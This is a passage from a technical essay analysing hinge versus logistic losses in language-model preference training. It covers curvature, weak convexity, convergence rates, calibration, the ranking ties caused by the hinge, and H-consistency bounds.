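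Language models are not log-linear in this sense, even if developers train only the last layer. Each token's distribution has its own normalising constant, which depends on the preceding text. The constants for the two responses cancel until the responses diverge, but not afterwards. The logarithm of each constant is convex in the last layer's parameters. In 1 − βρ, these logarithms have a plus sign for the preferred response and a minus sign for the rejected one. The minus sign makes the rejected response's terms concave, so the sum is in general not convex.

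### Curvature from many pairs

The hinge has no curvature on a single pair away from the kink, but its average over many different pairs can have some. Suppose the gaps in a large population of pairs have a probability density p, and add the same amount t to all of them. The average loss is

A(t) = E[ max(0, 1 − β(ρ + t)) ]

Its slope is −β times the share of pairs that are still short of the margin after the shift. As t grows, pairs cross the margin and the slope gets flatter. The second derivative is

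A''(t) = β p(1/β − t)

The curvature at t = 0 is therefore β times the density of pairs at the margin. At the start of training every gap is zero, so there is no density and A(t) is the hinge max(0, 1 − βt), which is linear near t = 0.

Later in training, the gaps spread out. Suppose β = 0.1, which puts the margin at a gap of 10, and the gaps have become normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 5. The density at 10 is then 0.048, so the average hinge loss has curvature 0.0048. The average logistic loss has curvature 0.0025 at the start of training and about 0.0022 at this later point. The average hinge loss therefore goes from no curvature to about twice that of the logistic loss. The local expansion misses this change because it uses only the starting point.

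SLiC-HF is different because its ranking term measures the lead by ℓ, which already varies between pairs under the reference policy. If ℓ_ref is roughly normal and centred near zero, with the standard deviation of about 47 that Yang and colleagues measured, its density at δ = 1 is about 0.0085. The average ranking term has this curvature from the first step. The smooth loss log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) has almost exactly the same average curvature, because ℓ_ref is spread over a much wider range than the one where the loss bends. Curvature this small restrains ℓ only weakly. With a starting slope of about −½, the expansion puts the minimum where ℓ has risen by about 60 for every pair.

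For log-linear policies, the second derivative is a matrix,

β² q(1) E[ d dᵀ | z = 1 ]

where q is the density of the scaled gap and the average covers only pairs exactly at the margin. *Smoothed Hinge Loss and ℓ¹ Support Vector Machines* (2018) derives the corresponding matrix for classification as an integral over the surface of examples at the margin. The printed integral lacks a division by the length of the weight vector. *Asymptotic distribution and sparsistency for l1-penalized parametric M-estimators* (2009) writes it with the density of the classifier's score at the kink, which the paper calls the "elbow".

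Statisticians use this curvature to work out how precisely a support vector machine estimates its weights. In 2008 Koo and colleagues derived a Bahadur representation for the linear support vector machine. This expresses the estimation error as an average of independent contributions from the examples, plus a remainder that becomes negligible in large samples. The error is therefore approximately normal, so statisticians can construct confidence intervals for the weights.

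These results do not hold at every weight vector. The 2009 paper requires a nonzero weight vector, as does *Distributed Inference for Linear Support Vector Machine* (2018), which obtains such a representation for data spread over several machines. *Statistical Inference for Smoothed Support Vector Machines in High Dimensions* (2026) directly assumes that the curvature is bounded away from zero in every direction. If the weight vector is zero, all examples receive the same score, so the score has no density. The corresponding case in preference training is θ = θ_ref, so the theory excludes the point around which the local expansion is taken.

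The theory can also fail at the end of training. In a support vector machine with k parameters, typically no more than about k examples lie exactly at the margin, so their share of the data shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. But a large language model has far more parameters than there are preference pairs. In the log-linear problem, if the feature differences of all pairs are at right angles and the penalty is light, every pair ends up exactly at the margin. The average loss then has a kink at its minimum, whereas the theory requires the distribution of margins to have a density there.

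### What remains true for a neural network

In a neural network, the gap is a nonlinear function of the weights, and the loss is no longer convex in them. It is usually still weakly convex. A function F is κ-weakly convex if F(θ) + (κ/2)|θ|² is convex, so κ limits how sharply F can bend downwards.

The proof for the hinge is short. Let c(θ) = 1 − βρ(θ), and let q(θ) = (κ/2)|θ|² with κ large enough to make c + q convex. Then

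max(0, c) + q = max(q, c + q)

Both functions on the right are convex, so their pointwise maximum is too. *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2018) cites the general version of this result, which covers any convex function with bounded slope applied to a smooth map whose derivative does not change too quickly.

When developers train only the last layer, we can bound κ explicitly. If the feature vectors entering that layer have norm at most B, the logarithm of each normalising constant has curvature at most B². Only the rejected response's constants contribute negative curvature to the loss, so κ is at most βB² times the average number of tokens in the rejected responses. The guarantee therefore weakens as rejected responses get longer.

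Without convexity, there may be no line that touches the graph at a given point and never rises above it, so subgradients need a new definition. The Clarke subdifferential at a point contains the limits of gradients at nearby points where the gradient exists, as those points approach it, and all weighted averages of these limits. For a pair whose gap has a nonzero gradient and sits on the kink, it consists of the vectors −αβ∇ρ with α between 0 and 1, where the α are the same weights as in the dual. A point is stationary if its Clarke subdifferential contains zero.

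A stationary point need not be a minimum. The function |x² − 1|, which Davis and Drusvyatskiy use in one of their illustrations, has minima at the kinks x = 1 and x = −1, but it is also stationary at x = 0, a local maximum. As x approaches the minimum at 1, the slope stays near 2 or −2, so we cannot rely on a small gradient to tell us that training is nearly done.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy measure progress with the Moreau envelope of the whole training objective as a function of the weights, not of the scalar hinge. If the envelope's gradient is small at θ, some nearly stationary point lies close to θ. *Stochastic Methods for Composite and Weakly Convex Optimization Problems* had already shown that such training converges with probability 1, but without a rate. *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate O(k^(−1/4)) on weakly convex functions* (2018) proved a rate, and Davis and Drusvyatskiy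 extended it to a larger family of methods. *Step-Size Stability in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) still uses the same measure for weakly convex objectives.

For the GPO hinge, the bound takes a simple form. The loss is exactly 1 at the reference policy and can never fall below 0. Suppose the gradient of every gap has length at most G and the objective is κ-weakly convex. With an envelope of width 1/(2κ) and the best constant learning rate, T steps of stochastic subgradient descent give

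E[ |∇env|² ] ≤ 8βG √(κ/T)

The expectation is over the random choice of pairs and of one of the T policies visited during training. Because the bound is on the squared gradient norm, halving the guaranteed norm takes 16 times as many steps.

### The same argument in a fine-tuning paper

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, follow this route for a different hinge. They want to limit rare but severe failures, so they maximise the average reward of the worst fraction a of a model's responses. This average equals

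max over h of { h − (1/a) E[ max(0, h − R) ] }

where R is the reward of a response minus the KL charge. The hinge is zero for responses that score above the threshold h. A second network learns to predict the threshold. At the kink, where R = h, their algorithm uses a slope of 1, one of the permitted values between 0 and 1. They prove that the squared gradient of the envelope falls in proportion to 1/√T.

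Their theorem assumes that the objective is weakly convex, but their argument for this has a gap. They show that the hinge term is weakly convex for each fixed response, then write that taking expectations preserves the property. This is true if the responses come from a fixed distribution, but here they come from the policy being trained, so changing the parameters also changes the distribution.

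Li and colleagues face the same difficulty with their term r|z|. They point out that the term is convex for each fixed pair, but sampling the pairs from the policy can destroy convexity. For log-linear policies with finitely many responses, they prove that the average of |ρ| is still weakly convex, with a constant of at most 16B² + 4DB³, where B bounds the length of the features and D bounds the distance from θ_ref. Liu and colleagues' argument would need such a bound for neural networks. Preference training on stored pairs does not need one, because the pairs stay the same while the policy changes.

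### Does a smooth loss train faster?

Smooth losses have better convergence guarantees than the hinge in some settings but not all. The table shows how fast the guaranteed error shrinks with the number of steps T. "Sampled gradients" means each step uses a random batch of pairs. In the last row, the error is the squared gradient of the objective or of its envelope.

| Setting | Hinge | Smooth loss |
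|---|---|---|
| Convex, exact gradients | 1/√T | 1/T |
| Convex, sampled gradients | 1/√T | 1/√T |
| Convex with a squared penalty, sampled gradients | 1/T | 1/T |
| Neural network, sampled gradients | 1/√T | 1/√T |

The difference in the first row is large. Suppose the minimiser is one unit from the starting point and the loss has slope at most 1. The standard bound for the hinge requires a million steps to guarantee an excess loss of at most 0.001. For a smooth loss with curvature at most 1, 500 steps are enough. With sampled gradients, the randomness of the batches limits the rate whether or not the loss has a kink. Preference training uses batches, so these guarantees give no reason to expect that smoothing the hinge would speed up training. They are worst-case bounds, however, and the two losses could still behave differently in practice.

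The linear-core surrogates of Mohri and Zhong aim for the 1/T rate while keeping the straight segment around zero. They start from a smooth convex function Φ that is rising at zero. In the one-sided version, the loss is a straight line of slope −1 up to z = 1 and continues as Φ(1 − z)/Φ'(0). If Φ is the logistic function log(1 + e^u), this gives

- 1 − z + 2 log 2, for z ≤ 1
- 2 log(1 + e^(1−z)), for z > 1

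The two pieces have the same value and slope at z = 1, so the loss has no kink there, and its curvature never exceeds ½. The symmetric version also curves to the left of z = −1. If Φ is the exponential function, the curvature there grows without limit, so the usual proof of the 1/T rate, which needs bounded curvature, does not apply to the symmetric version over the whole line.

Removing the kink in this way also removes the stopping point. At z = 3 the logistic version still has a slope of −0.24, and it keeps raising the gap on unanimous pairs, as DPO does. This is a consequence of the choice of Φ and not of the construction. Take Φ(u) instead to be the Moreau envelope of width 1 of the ordinary hinge, evaluated at z = −u. Mohri and Zhong's formula then gives

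- 3/2 − z, for z ≤ 1
- ½(2 − z)², for 1 < z < 2
- 0, for z ≥ 2

This loss is linear around the reference policy, has no kink, and has curvature at most 1. Its gradient is zero from z = 2 onward. It is the same envelope shifted one unit to the right, so a familiar smoothed hinge belongs to their family if its curved part lies far enough to the right.

Mohri and Zhong tested their losses on classification and sequence tagging, not on preference pairs. The 23-fold speed-up they report over structured support vector machines comes from less computation per step, because a smooth loss let them estimate the gradient by sampling instead of computing it over all pairs of labels.

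Another option is to keep the hinge and change the step. In the prox-linear method, one of those that Davis and Drusvyatskiy analyse, each step replaces the gap by its linear approximation but leaves the hinge as it is, and adds a squared penalty on the length of the step. For one pair this is the dual problem from above, with λ equal to one over the step size s. If g is the gradient of the gap and z < 1, the step is

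sαβg, with α = min( 1, (1 − z)/(sβ²|g|²) )

The prox-linear step equals an ordinary gradient step unless that step would overshoot the margin, in which case it is shortened to end at the margin, as far as the linear approximation holds. In the toy problem, an ordinary step of size 15 overshoots to (10, 0, −10), while the prox-linear step of the same size ends at (1, 0, −1). In experiments outside language modelling, Davis and Drusvyatskiy found such methods much less sensitive to the step size. With a batch of pairs, each step requires computing a separate gradient for every pair and solving a small dual problem.

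### Where large-model training departs from the theory

Developers of language models normally use adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients. The convergence proof requires the average update to be a subgradient times a single learning rate. The proof shows that each step brings θ closer, on average, to a nearby point with a lower or equal loss, which can fail when learning rates differ between weights.

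Using the smaller learning rate in the term that measures progress does not extend Liu and colleagues' proof to separate rates for the policy and the threshold network, although they remark that it does. Suppose the policy's part of the update contributes 3 units of progress towards the nearby point per unit of learning rate, and the threshold network's part contributes −2. With both rates at 0.1, the step makes progress of 0.1. With rates of 0.1 and 1, it makes progress of 0.3 − 2 = −1.7, so it moves away from the point. Rescaling the axes along which we measure distance repairs the proof if the ratio between the rates stays fixed, but this does not cover Adam, which changes the ratios at every step and for every weight. Momentum and the clipping of large gradients also make the average update differ from a subgradient.

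The theory also needs constants that bound the gradient of the gap and how quickly that gradient changes. Liu and colleagues assume such bounds for the parameter values reached during training, but nobody can check them in advance for a large model. They also assume that the reward minus the KL penalty is bounded, although the log-ratio in that penalty can become arbitrarily large. This last assumption is unnecessary for the hinge on stored pairs.

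Finally, the guarantee applies to a checkpoint drawn at random from the whole run, with probability proportional to its learning rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they follow common practice and use the final checkpoint instead. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of a run, so the theorem gives little weight to the policy that developers keep.

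## Does a low hinge loss mean that responses are ranked correctly?

Training directly optimizes only the loss, but preferences are collected to rank responses as people would. The two are linked because the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) is at least 1 on every pair with z ≤ 0, so the share of such pairs cannot exceed the average loss. If the average loss is 0.05, at most 5% of the pairs are tied or have the wrong sign.

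A loss that low requires raters who almost always agree. If 60% of the labels on a pair favour one response and 40% favour the other, the average loss on that pair cannot fall below 0.8. Even at that minimum, the same argument shows only that the error rate is at most 80%. When raters disagree, the useful measure is how far the loss exceeds its lowest possible value.

The measure of ranking is again the rate of agreement with raters, and Wills and colleagues give half credit when z = 0. The same results hold for the ranking term of SLiC-HF with ℓ/δ in place of z, so a correct sign of ℓ/δ means that the preferred response is outright more probable.

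### One pair and many raters

With a 73% majority, the expected hinge loss on a pair is lowest at z = 1. For a general share p of people who prefer y₁ to y₂, and with z as the scaled gap of y₁ over y₂, the expected loss is

p · max(0, 1 − z) + (1 − p) · max(0, 1 + z)

Its graph consists of three straight pieces:

- p(1 − z), with slope −p, for z ≤ −1
- 1 − (2p − 1)z, with slope −(2p − 1), for −1 ≤ z ≤ 1
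- (1 − p)(1 + z), with slope 1 − p, for z ≥ 1

The minimum is therefore at z = 1 for every p between ½ and 1, so the strength of the preference can't be read from the trained policy. The logistic loss, by contrast, has its minimum at z = 0.41 for a 60% majority and at z = 2.20 for a 90% majority. The value of the hinge loss at its minimum does depend on p. It equals 2(1 − p), which is 0.8 for the 60% majority and 0.2 for the 90% majority.

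With β = 1 and two responses that are equally likely under π_ref, DPO gives the preferred response a probability of 60% in the first case and 90% in the second, while the hinge gives it 73% in both. The hinge therefore moves the policy further than DPO does when the majority is below 73%, and less far when it is above 73%. If we read σ(z) as a forecast of how people will choose, the hinge loss leads to a forecast of 73% for every pair with a divided vote.

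The hinge minimiser is also very sensitive to close votes. It is z = 1 if 51 of 100 raters prefer y₁ and z = −1 if 49 do, while the logistic minimiser moves only from 0.04 to −0.04. At exactly 50%, every z from −1 to 1 has the same expected hinge loss.

Disagreement does help in one way, by penalizing overshoot. Past the margin, the loss rises with slope 1 − p, which is 0.4 for a pair with a 60% majority and 0.1 for one with a 90% majority. In the toy problem with unanimous labels, the logits (10, 0, −10) had zero loss. If 10% of the labels in each comparison went the other way, the average loss of that policy would be 1.43, worse than the reference policy's loss of 1.

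### Which convex losses get the sign right?

The general theory of surrogate losses comes from *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006). The paper calls a loss classification-calibrated if, for every p other than ½, the lowest expected loss is strictly higher when z must be zero or have the wrong sign. For the hinge with p > ½, this constraint raises the lowest expected loss from 2(1 − p) to 1, so the hinge is classification-calibrated.

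For convex losses they prove a simple test. A convex loss f is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope there. To see why this is enough, take the slope of the expected loss at z = 0:

p f'(0) − (1 − p) f'(0) = (2p − 1) f'(0)

If p > ½ and f'(0) < 0, this is negative. A convex function with a negative slope at zero can only reach its minimum to the right of zero. Kinks away from zero, such as the ordinary hinge's kink at z = 1, don't change this.

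A kink in f at zero can produce a tie even when a majority prefers one response. Suppose the slope of f jumps at zero from −A on the left to −B on the right, with A > B ≥ 0. Just to the right of zero, the expected loss has slope (1 − p)A − pB, which is not negative as long as p ≤ A/(A + B), so any majority up to that size leaves the minimum at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give an example with A = 2 and B = 1, where the loss is e^(−2z) for z ≤ 0 and e^(−z) for z > 0. This loss is strictly convex and always decreasing, yet it gives a tie for every majority up to two thirds.

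The zero-margin hinge max(0, −z) has A = 1 and B = 0, so a tie minimises its expected loss however large the majority, and is the only minimiser when the labels are divided. RRHF uses this hinge on average log-probabilities, so on a pair with divided labels its ranking term is lowest when both responses have the same average. Any difference between the averages must come from RRHF's likelihood term or from the limits of the model.

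Tang and colleagues state a weaker version of the theorem in an appendix to the GPO paper. It requires f to be continuously differentiable everywhere, which needlessly excludes the hinge. They still correctly claim the sign property for all six of their losses. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers the hinge. Neither theorem covers the Savage loss, (1 − σ(z))², because it is not convex, but its expected value is lowest when σ(z) = p, so it has the same minimiser as the logistic loss.

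### How much accuracy a small excess loss guarantees

Classification calibration guarantees that the ranking becomes optimal as the excess loss goes to zero. When the excess is above zero, Bartlett and colleagues derive the best possible bound for each loss. They do this by comparing the lowest expected loss overall with the lowest expected loss when the sign is wrong or zero, as a function of the size of the majority.

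For the hinge, the difference between the two is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1. The loss in accuracy from ranking the pair wrongly is also p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Averaging over pairs gives

shortfall in accuracy ≤ excess hinge loss

An excess of 0.02 therefore guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.02, compared with 0.2 under the square-root bound for the logistic loss.

| Loss | Best z, 60% majority | Best z, 90% majority | Shortfall guaranteed by an excess of 0.02 |
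|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Squared | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Truncated quadratic | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Exponential | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| Savage | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0.28 |

The last column depends on the scale of each loss, since doubling a loss doubles its excess without changing the policy. Whatever the scale, halving the bound on the shortfall requires halving the excess hinge loss, but for any other loss in the table it requires cutting the excess to about a quarter when the excess is small.

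The logistic loss has a weaker bound because of its shape, not because of a loose proof. On a pair with a 60% majority, a policy with z just below zero agrees with 40% of raters when it could agree with 60%, a shortfall of 0.2. The policy's expected logistic loss is only 0.020 above the minimum, because the expected loss is nearly flat between z = 0 and its minimum at z = 0.41. The policy's expected hinge loss is 0.2 above the minimum. Bartlett and colleagues show that losses that curve less around zero have better bounds. The linear segment in Mohri and Zhong's losses relies on the same effect.

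These bounds don't show that the hinge is the better loss overall, because they start from excesses in different losses, and training need not reach the same excess in both. Bartlett and colleagues show that the excess in a strictly convex loss can shrink faster as the data grows. In favourable cases it falls nearly in proportion to 1/n for n examples, compared with 1/√n from the standard argument. Taking the square root of that excess then gives roughly 1/√n, the same rate that the standard argument gives for the hinge.

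The logistic bound also improves when few votes are close, but the hinge bound does not. If the majority is at least 70% on every pair, an argument from the same paper limits the shortfall to 4.9 times the excess logistic loss. An excess of 0.02 then guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.10 instead of 0.20, and an excess of 0.001 guarantees at most 0.005 instead of 0.045.

More importantly, the bounds compare a model with a predictor that can choose a separate z for every pair, which a policy cannot do.

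### Three responses and one set of scores

Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with 60% preferring y₁ to y₂ and 65% preferring y₂ to y₃. Multiplying the odds implies that 73.6% prefer y₁ to y₃. All three pairs occur equally often, and the policy can give the responses any scores. Let a be the score of y₁ minus the score of y₂, and b the score of y₂ minus the score of y₃, both scaled by β. The scaled gap between y₁ and y₃ is then a + b.

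The logistic loss is lowest at a = 0.41 and b = 0.62. The third gap is then 1.02, which equals the log-odds of a 73.6% majority, so the loss on each of the three pairs is at its minimum and the ranking is correct.

The hinge loss would require all three gaps to equal 1, which is impossible. Its minimiser is a = 0 and b = 1, which ties y₁ with y₂ and puts y₃ one margin below them.

We can check this with subgradients. At a = 0, the first pair is on a straight piece with slope −0.2. The second and third pairs are at their kinks, with subgradients from −0.3 to 0.35 for the second and from −0.472 to 0.264 for the third. We choose −0.2 for the second pair and 0.2 for the third, which makes the slope −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 in both a and b. Zero is a subgradient, so the point is a minimum. It is the only minimum because both chosen values lie strictly inside their ranges, and any change to a or b moves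 at least one of the two pairs off its kink.

y₁ and y₂ tie because slightly raising y₁ or lowering y₂ would increase the total loss. Raising y₁ by a small amount t reduces the loss on its comparison with y₂ by 0.2t but adds 0.264t on its comparison with y₃, where y₁ already leads by a full margin and 26.4% of raters disagree. Lowering y₂ by t also reduces the loss on its comparison with y₁ by 0.2t, but it adds 0.3t on its comparison with y₃ because y₂ then leads y₃ by less than the margin.

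| Policy | Gap y₁ over y₂ | Gap y₂ over y₃ | Average hinge loss | Average logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, all tied | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.693 |
| Hinge minimiser, y₁ and y₂ tied | 0 | 1 | 0.743 | 0.645 |
| y₁ slightly below y₂ | −0.05 | 1 | 0.754 | 0.647 |
| Logistic minimiser, correct order | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.756 | 0.633 |
| One margin apart, correct order | 1 | 1 | 0.764 | 0.677 |

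A policy that ranks y₁ below y₂ has a lower hinge loss here than two policies that rank all three responses correctly. The bound from the previous section still holds, but no policy can reduce the excess to zero. If each pair could have its own gap, the average hinge loss could fall to 0.676. The best set of scores has a loss of 0.743, an excess of 0.067. The actual shortfall for these scores is 0.033, because they get half credit on one pair out of three.

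The tie can substantially affect what the model writes. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the logistic minimiser produces y₁ 98% of the time, while the hinge minimiser produces y₁ and y₂ about half the time each. DPO is more extreme here because a small β turns even a modest difference in reward into a large difference in probability.

When all pairs are equally frequent, minimising the hinge loss ties the top two responses whenever the majority's margin between them, 2p₁₂ − 1, is smaller than both 1 − p₁₃ and 2p₂₃ − 1. In the example these numbers are 0.2, 0.264 and 0.3. The result also depends on how often each pair is compared. If the data contained 40% more comparisons of y₁ with y₂ than of each other pair, the reduction in loss would rise from 0.2t to 0.28t, and the minimiser would move to gaps of 1 and 1. The logistic minimiser does not depend on these frequencies if the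 Bradley-Terry model holds.

Tang and colleagues prove nothing about the sign property for models that give each response a single score. They conjecture that some of the results will carry over in practice, for example when the Bradley-Terry model holds approximately. With the hinge loss, the sign property can fail even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

### Why the hinge sorts responses into tiers

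Wills and colleagues have a convenient test for whether a set of pairwise targets can come from scores. Write f(y₁, y₂) for the target gap of y₁ over y₂. Scores with these gaps exist exactly when

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁) = 0

for every three responses. The average square of this sum is what they call the triangle-curl. The targets of the logistic loss are the log-odds of the preferences, so its sum is zero exactly under the Bradley-Terry model. For the hinge, three responses with a consistent majority order have targets 1, 1 and −1, and the sum is 1. It cannot be zero unless some pair is evenly split or unanimous, since only then does the hinge leave room in its target.

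With more responses, the hinge produces tiers. If it has a minimiser and all scores are free to vary, it has one in which every scaled gap is a whole number. To prove this, we take any minimiser and group the responses whose scaled gaps are whole numbers. Shifting one group slightly changes only its gaps to other groups. None of these is a whole number, so no pair crosses a kink and the loss changes linearly. The slope must be zero at a minimum, so the loss stays constant as we keep shifting the group until it merges with another. We repeat this until one group remains.

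If the minimiser is unique, any two responses therefore have either equal scores or scores at least one margin apart. To put ten responses in strict order, the first and last scores must differ by at least nine margins, and every rater who prefers the last response to the first adds to the loss from that separation. When many responses are close in quality, tying them often gives a lower loss.

Minimising the hinge loss can give two responses equal scores even when every rater prefers the same one. Suppose all raters prefer y₁ to y₂, and there are ten other responses, with raters evenly split on every pair of the ten. Let 65% prefer y₁ to each of the ten and 62% prefer y₂ to each of them, with every pair compared equally often. Such votes can come from raters who each have a consistent ranking. The unique minimiser gives y₁ and y₂ the same score, one margin above each of the others. Raising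 y₁'s score by t would reduce the loss on the unanimous pair by t, but add 0.35t for each of the ten others, or 3.5t in total. Lowering y₂'s score by t would also reduce the loss on the unanimous pair by t, but add 2.4t in total for the ten others.

A response everyone prefers should get the higher reward, a requirement that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) call Pareto optimality. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, they show that strictly convex losses, including the logistic loss, can violate it when the reward function comes from a restricted class, such as polynomials of a fixed degree. Their theorem does not cover the hinge loss, which is not strictly convex, but the hinge loss can violate the requirement even when the rewards are unrestricted.

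### What the theory of ranking says about the hinge

The failure with three responses was known well before preference training of language models. In *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, Gao and Zhou (2012) study how to rank positive items above negative ones, such as relevant search results above irrelevant ones. The aim is to maximise AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A loss is consistent with AUC if driving the loss to its lowest possible value always drives AUC to its highest. Gao and Zhou credit Uematsu and Lee with a 2011 proof that the hinge loss is not consistent with AUC, and give a shorter proof.

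Their problem is closely related to preference training under the Bradley-Terry model. Let η(x) be the chance that item x is positive. Given that exactly one of two items is positive, the odds that it is x and not x' are

[η(x)/(1 − η(x))] / [η(x')/(1 − η(x'))]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward log[η/(1 − η)], except that pairs have unequal weights because some are more likely than others to contain one positive and one negative item. In Gao and Zhou's three-item counterexample, the hinge loss ties the two items least likely to be positive. Chances of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60 satisfy the counterexample's conditions.

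Classification calibration is therefore necessary for consistency with AUC but not sufficient. Gao and Zhou prove that a convex loss is consistent with AUC if it is differentiable everywhere, never increases, and has a negative slope at zero. The logistic, exponential and truncated quadratic losses meet these conditions. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies AUC optimisation to reinforcement learning and cites Gao and Zhou's result for the logistic and exponential losses.

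A smoothed hinge is also consistent, however narrow the smoothing. Gao and Zhou's version replaces the kink with a parabola between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the resulting loss is the hinge's Moreau envelope of width 2ε, moved to the right by ε. In the example with three responses, this loss puts y₁ ahead of y₂, but only by about 1.5ε. With ε = 0.01 the lead is about 0.015, compared with 0.41 under the logistic loss. The trained policy is almost the same as under the original hinge, which is not consistent. With a finite dataset, small errors in the estimated preferences could easily reverse such a small lead.

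The hinge doesn't have this problem when the labels don't disagree. Gao and Zhou show that if the labels contain no noise, the shortfall in AUC is at most the excess hinge loss, and zero excess is attainable. This case is relevant to SLiC-HF when a ranking model orders the candidates for each document. The labels for that document then agree with a single ranking, and a sufficiently flexible policy can give every pair its full margin. Such a policy ranks the candidates in the ranking model's order, which may differ from the order people would choose.

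### When preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

Gao and Zhou contrast their positive result for the logistic loss with 2010 work by Duchi and colleagues, who studied a more general ranking problem in which the data for each query are a weighted graph of preferences. Duchi and colleagues found that the logistic, exponential and hinge losses are all inconsistent in this setting, even with little noise.

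The logistic loss can misrank responses when the Bradley-Terry model fails. Hollender and Kraiczy note that its minimiser ranks responses in the same order as the Borda rule from voting theory. When every pair is equally frequent and the scores are unrestricted, this means ranking by average win rate. Suppose 55% of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, 95% prefer y₂ to y₃ and 60% prefer y₁ to y₃. The majorities give the order y₁, y₂, y₃. But the average win rate is 57.5% for y₁ and 70% for y₂, so the logistic loss scores y₂ above y₁ by 0.37. The hinge loss scores the two equally. Its agreement with raters on that pair is 50%, slightly better than the logistic loss's 45%.

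If the majorities form a cycle, minimising any convex loss of this kind does not guarantee the best ranking. Suppose 60% of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, 60% prefer y₂ to y₃ and 60% prefer y₃ to y₁, and the three pairs have equal weight. Rotating the scores among the responses does not change the average loss. By convexity, averaging the three rotated versions gives equal scores and a loss at least as low, so a three-way tie is always a minimiser. The tie agrees with raters 50% of the time, while the order y₁, y₂, y₃ agrees with them 53% of the time. Calauzènes and colleagues proved more generally in 2012 that no surrogate loss that is convex in the scores can be calibrated for pairwise disagreement, the number of pairs a ranking gets wrong.

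Wills and colleagues show that, for DPO with unrestricted score functions, the lowest attainable excess logistic loss is at most the triangle-curl divided by 24, where the triangle-curl is averaged over three independently drawn responses. In the example with majorities of 55%, 95% and 60%, the upper bound on the average excess per pair of distinct responses is 0.10, and the actual value is 0.06. Their paper gives no corresponding bound for the hinge loss. They note that the test for whether targets can be represented as scores also applies to other losses, but that how its result affects the excess depends on the loss.

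In a milder departure, choices depend on the difference in reward, but through a function other than the logistic one. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, calls this function the link and treats it as unknown. Assuming the wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and the resulting policy. If all pairs are equally frequent and the scores are unrestricted, the logistic loss still ranks responses correctly for any strictly increasing link, because a response with a higher reward has a higher average win rate. However, the sizes of the reward differences will be wrong.

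Those sizes matter because the KL-regularised policy depends on them. Kallus fixes how far the policy may move from π_ref, which makes the overall scale of the rewards irrelevant, but their relative sizes still determine the policy. Under suitable conditions, comparisons among three or more responses are enough to recover these relative sizes without knowing the link, because reward differences are additive. The hinge also makes no assumption about the link, and on a single pair it gets the sign right for any strictly increasing link, but it does not recover the relative sizes. In the first example with three responses, the true reward differences are 0.41 and 0.62, while the hinge returns 0 and 1, which no rescaling can turn into the true values.

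If a dataset contains only two responses for each prompt, no third response can force a tie. If the policy could also fit each prompt separately, minimizing the hinge loss would give each pair its own best gap and rank the majority's preferred response higher in every pair. But a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one pair can still affect the gap for another.

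## What can be guaranteed for a limited class of models?

Classification theory guarantees that the shortfall is at most the excess hinge loss, meaning the hinge loss minus the lowest value that any function could reach. Because all of a language model's gaps depend on one set of weights, its excess may stay well above zero however long training lasts, and the bound then guarantees little.

Learning theorists get round this by comparing a model with the best one in its own class H, for example all the policies that one network can represent. Following work by Awasthi and colleagues in 2022, they call a loss H-consistent if

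err(h) − err* + M_err ≤ Γ( loss(h) − loss* + M_loss )

for every model h in H and every distribution of preference pairs. Here err(h) is the share of pairs that the model orders wrongly, loss(h) is its average surrogate loss, and the stars mark the lowest values in H. Γ is a non-decreasing function with Γ(0) = 0. The two M terms are minimizability gaps:

M_loss = loss* − (average over pairs of the lowest loss that any model in H reaches on that pair)

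Different models may be best on different pairs, so the quantity in brackets can be lower than any single model's loss. M_err is the same difference for the ranking error. If H contains every possible function, both differences are zero and the bound reduces to the older one.

In the earlier example with majorities of 60%, 65% and 73.6%, M_loss is 0.067, the excess hinge loss that remains under the best single set of scores. M_err is zero, because the correct order minimises the error on every pair. With the hinge loss and unrestricted scores, Γ(t) = t, so even a fully trained model may fall short by 0.067. The hinge minimiser falls short by exactly 0.067 if we count its tie between y₁ and y₂ as the wrong order.

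The logistic loss has no such gap in this example. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that its minimizability gap is zero whenever preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and H contains the true reward.

### A theorem against ranking losses

The main negative result of *Mind the Gap* is that for some classes no useful Γ exists. It has three conditions:

- H contains the zero model, which gives every response the same score. If the scores are implicit rewards, this is the reference policy.
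- For every pair, H contains models that rank it in either order.
- For every ε > 0 there is a pair whose two scores differ by less than ε under every model in H.

Mohri and Zhong call the last condition equicontinuity. When all three conditions hold, any Γ that is continuous at zero must be at least 1 everywhere, so the bound gives no information, because an error rate never exceeds 1.

The proof needs only one pair, chosen so that no model in H separates its two scores by as much as ε. Suppose all raters prefer the second response, and a tie counts as a win for the first. The zero model then has an error of 1, while the best model has an error of 0. The zero model's hinge loss is 1, and every model's loss is at least 1 − ε because the scores differ by less than ε. Both minimizability gaps are zero, since there is only one pair. The zero model therefore has an excess loss of at most ε but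 an excess error of 1, and letting ε shrink to 0 gives Γ(0) ≥ 1. The same argument works for any loss that is continuous and never increases.

In preference training, the counterexample is an untrained policy together with a pair whose gap training can hardly change.

### Two bounds that use a margin

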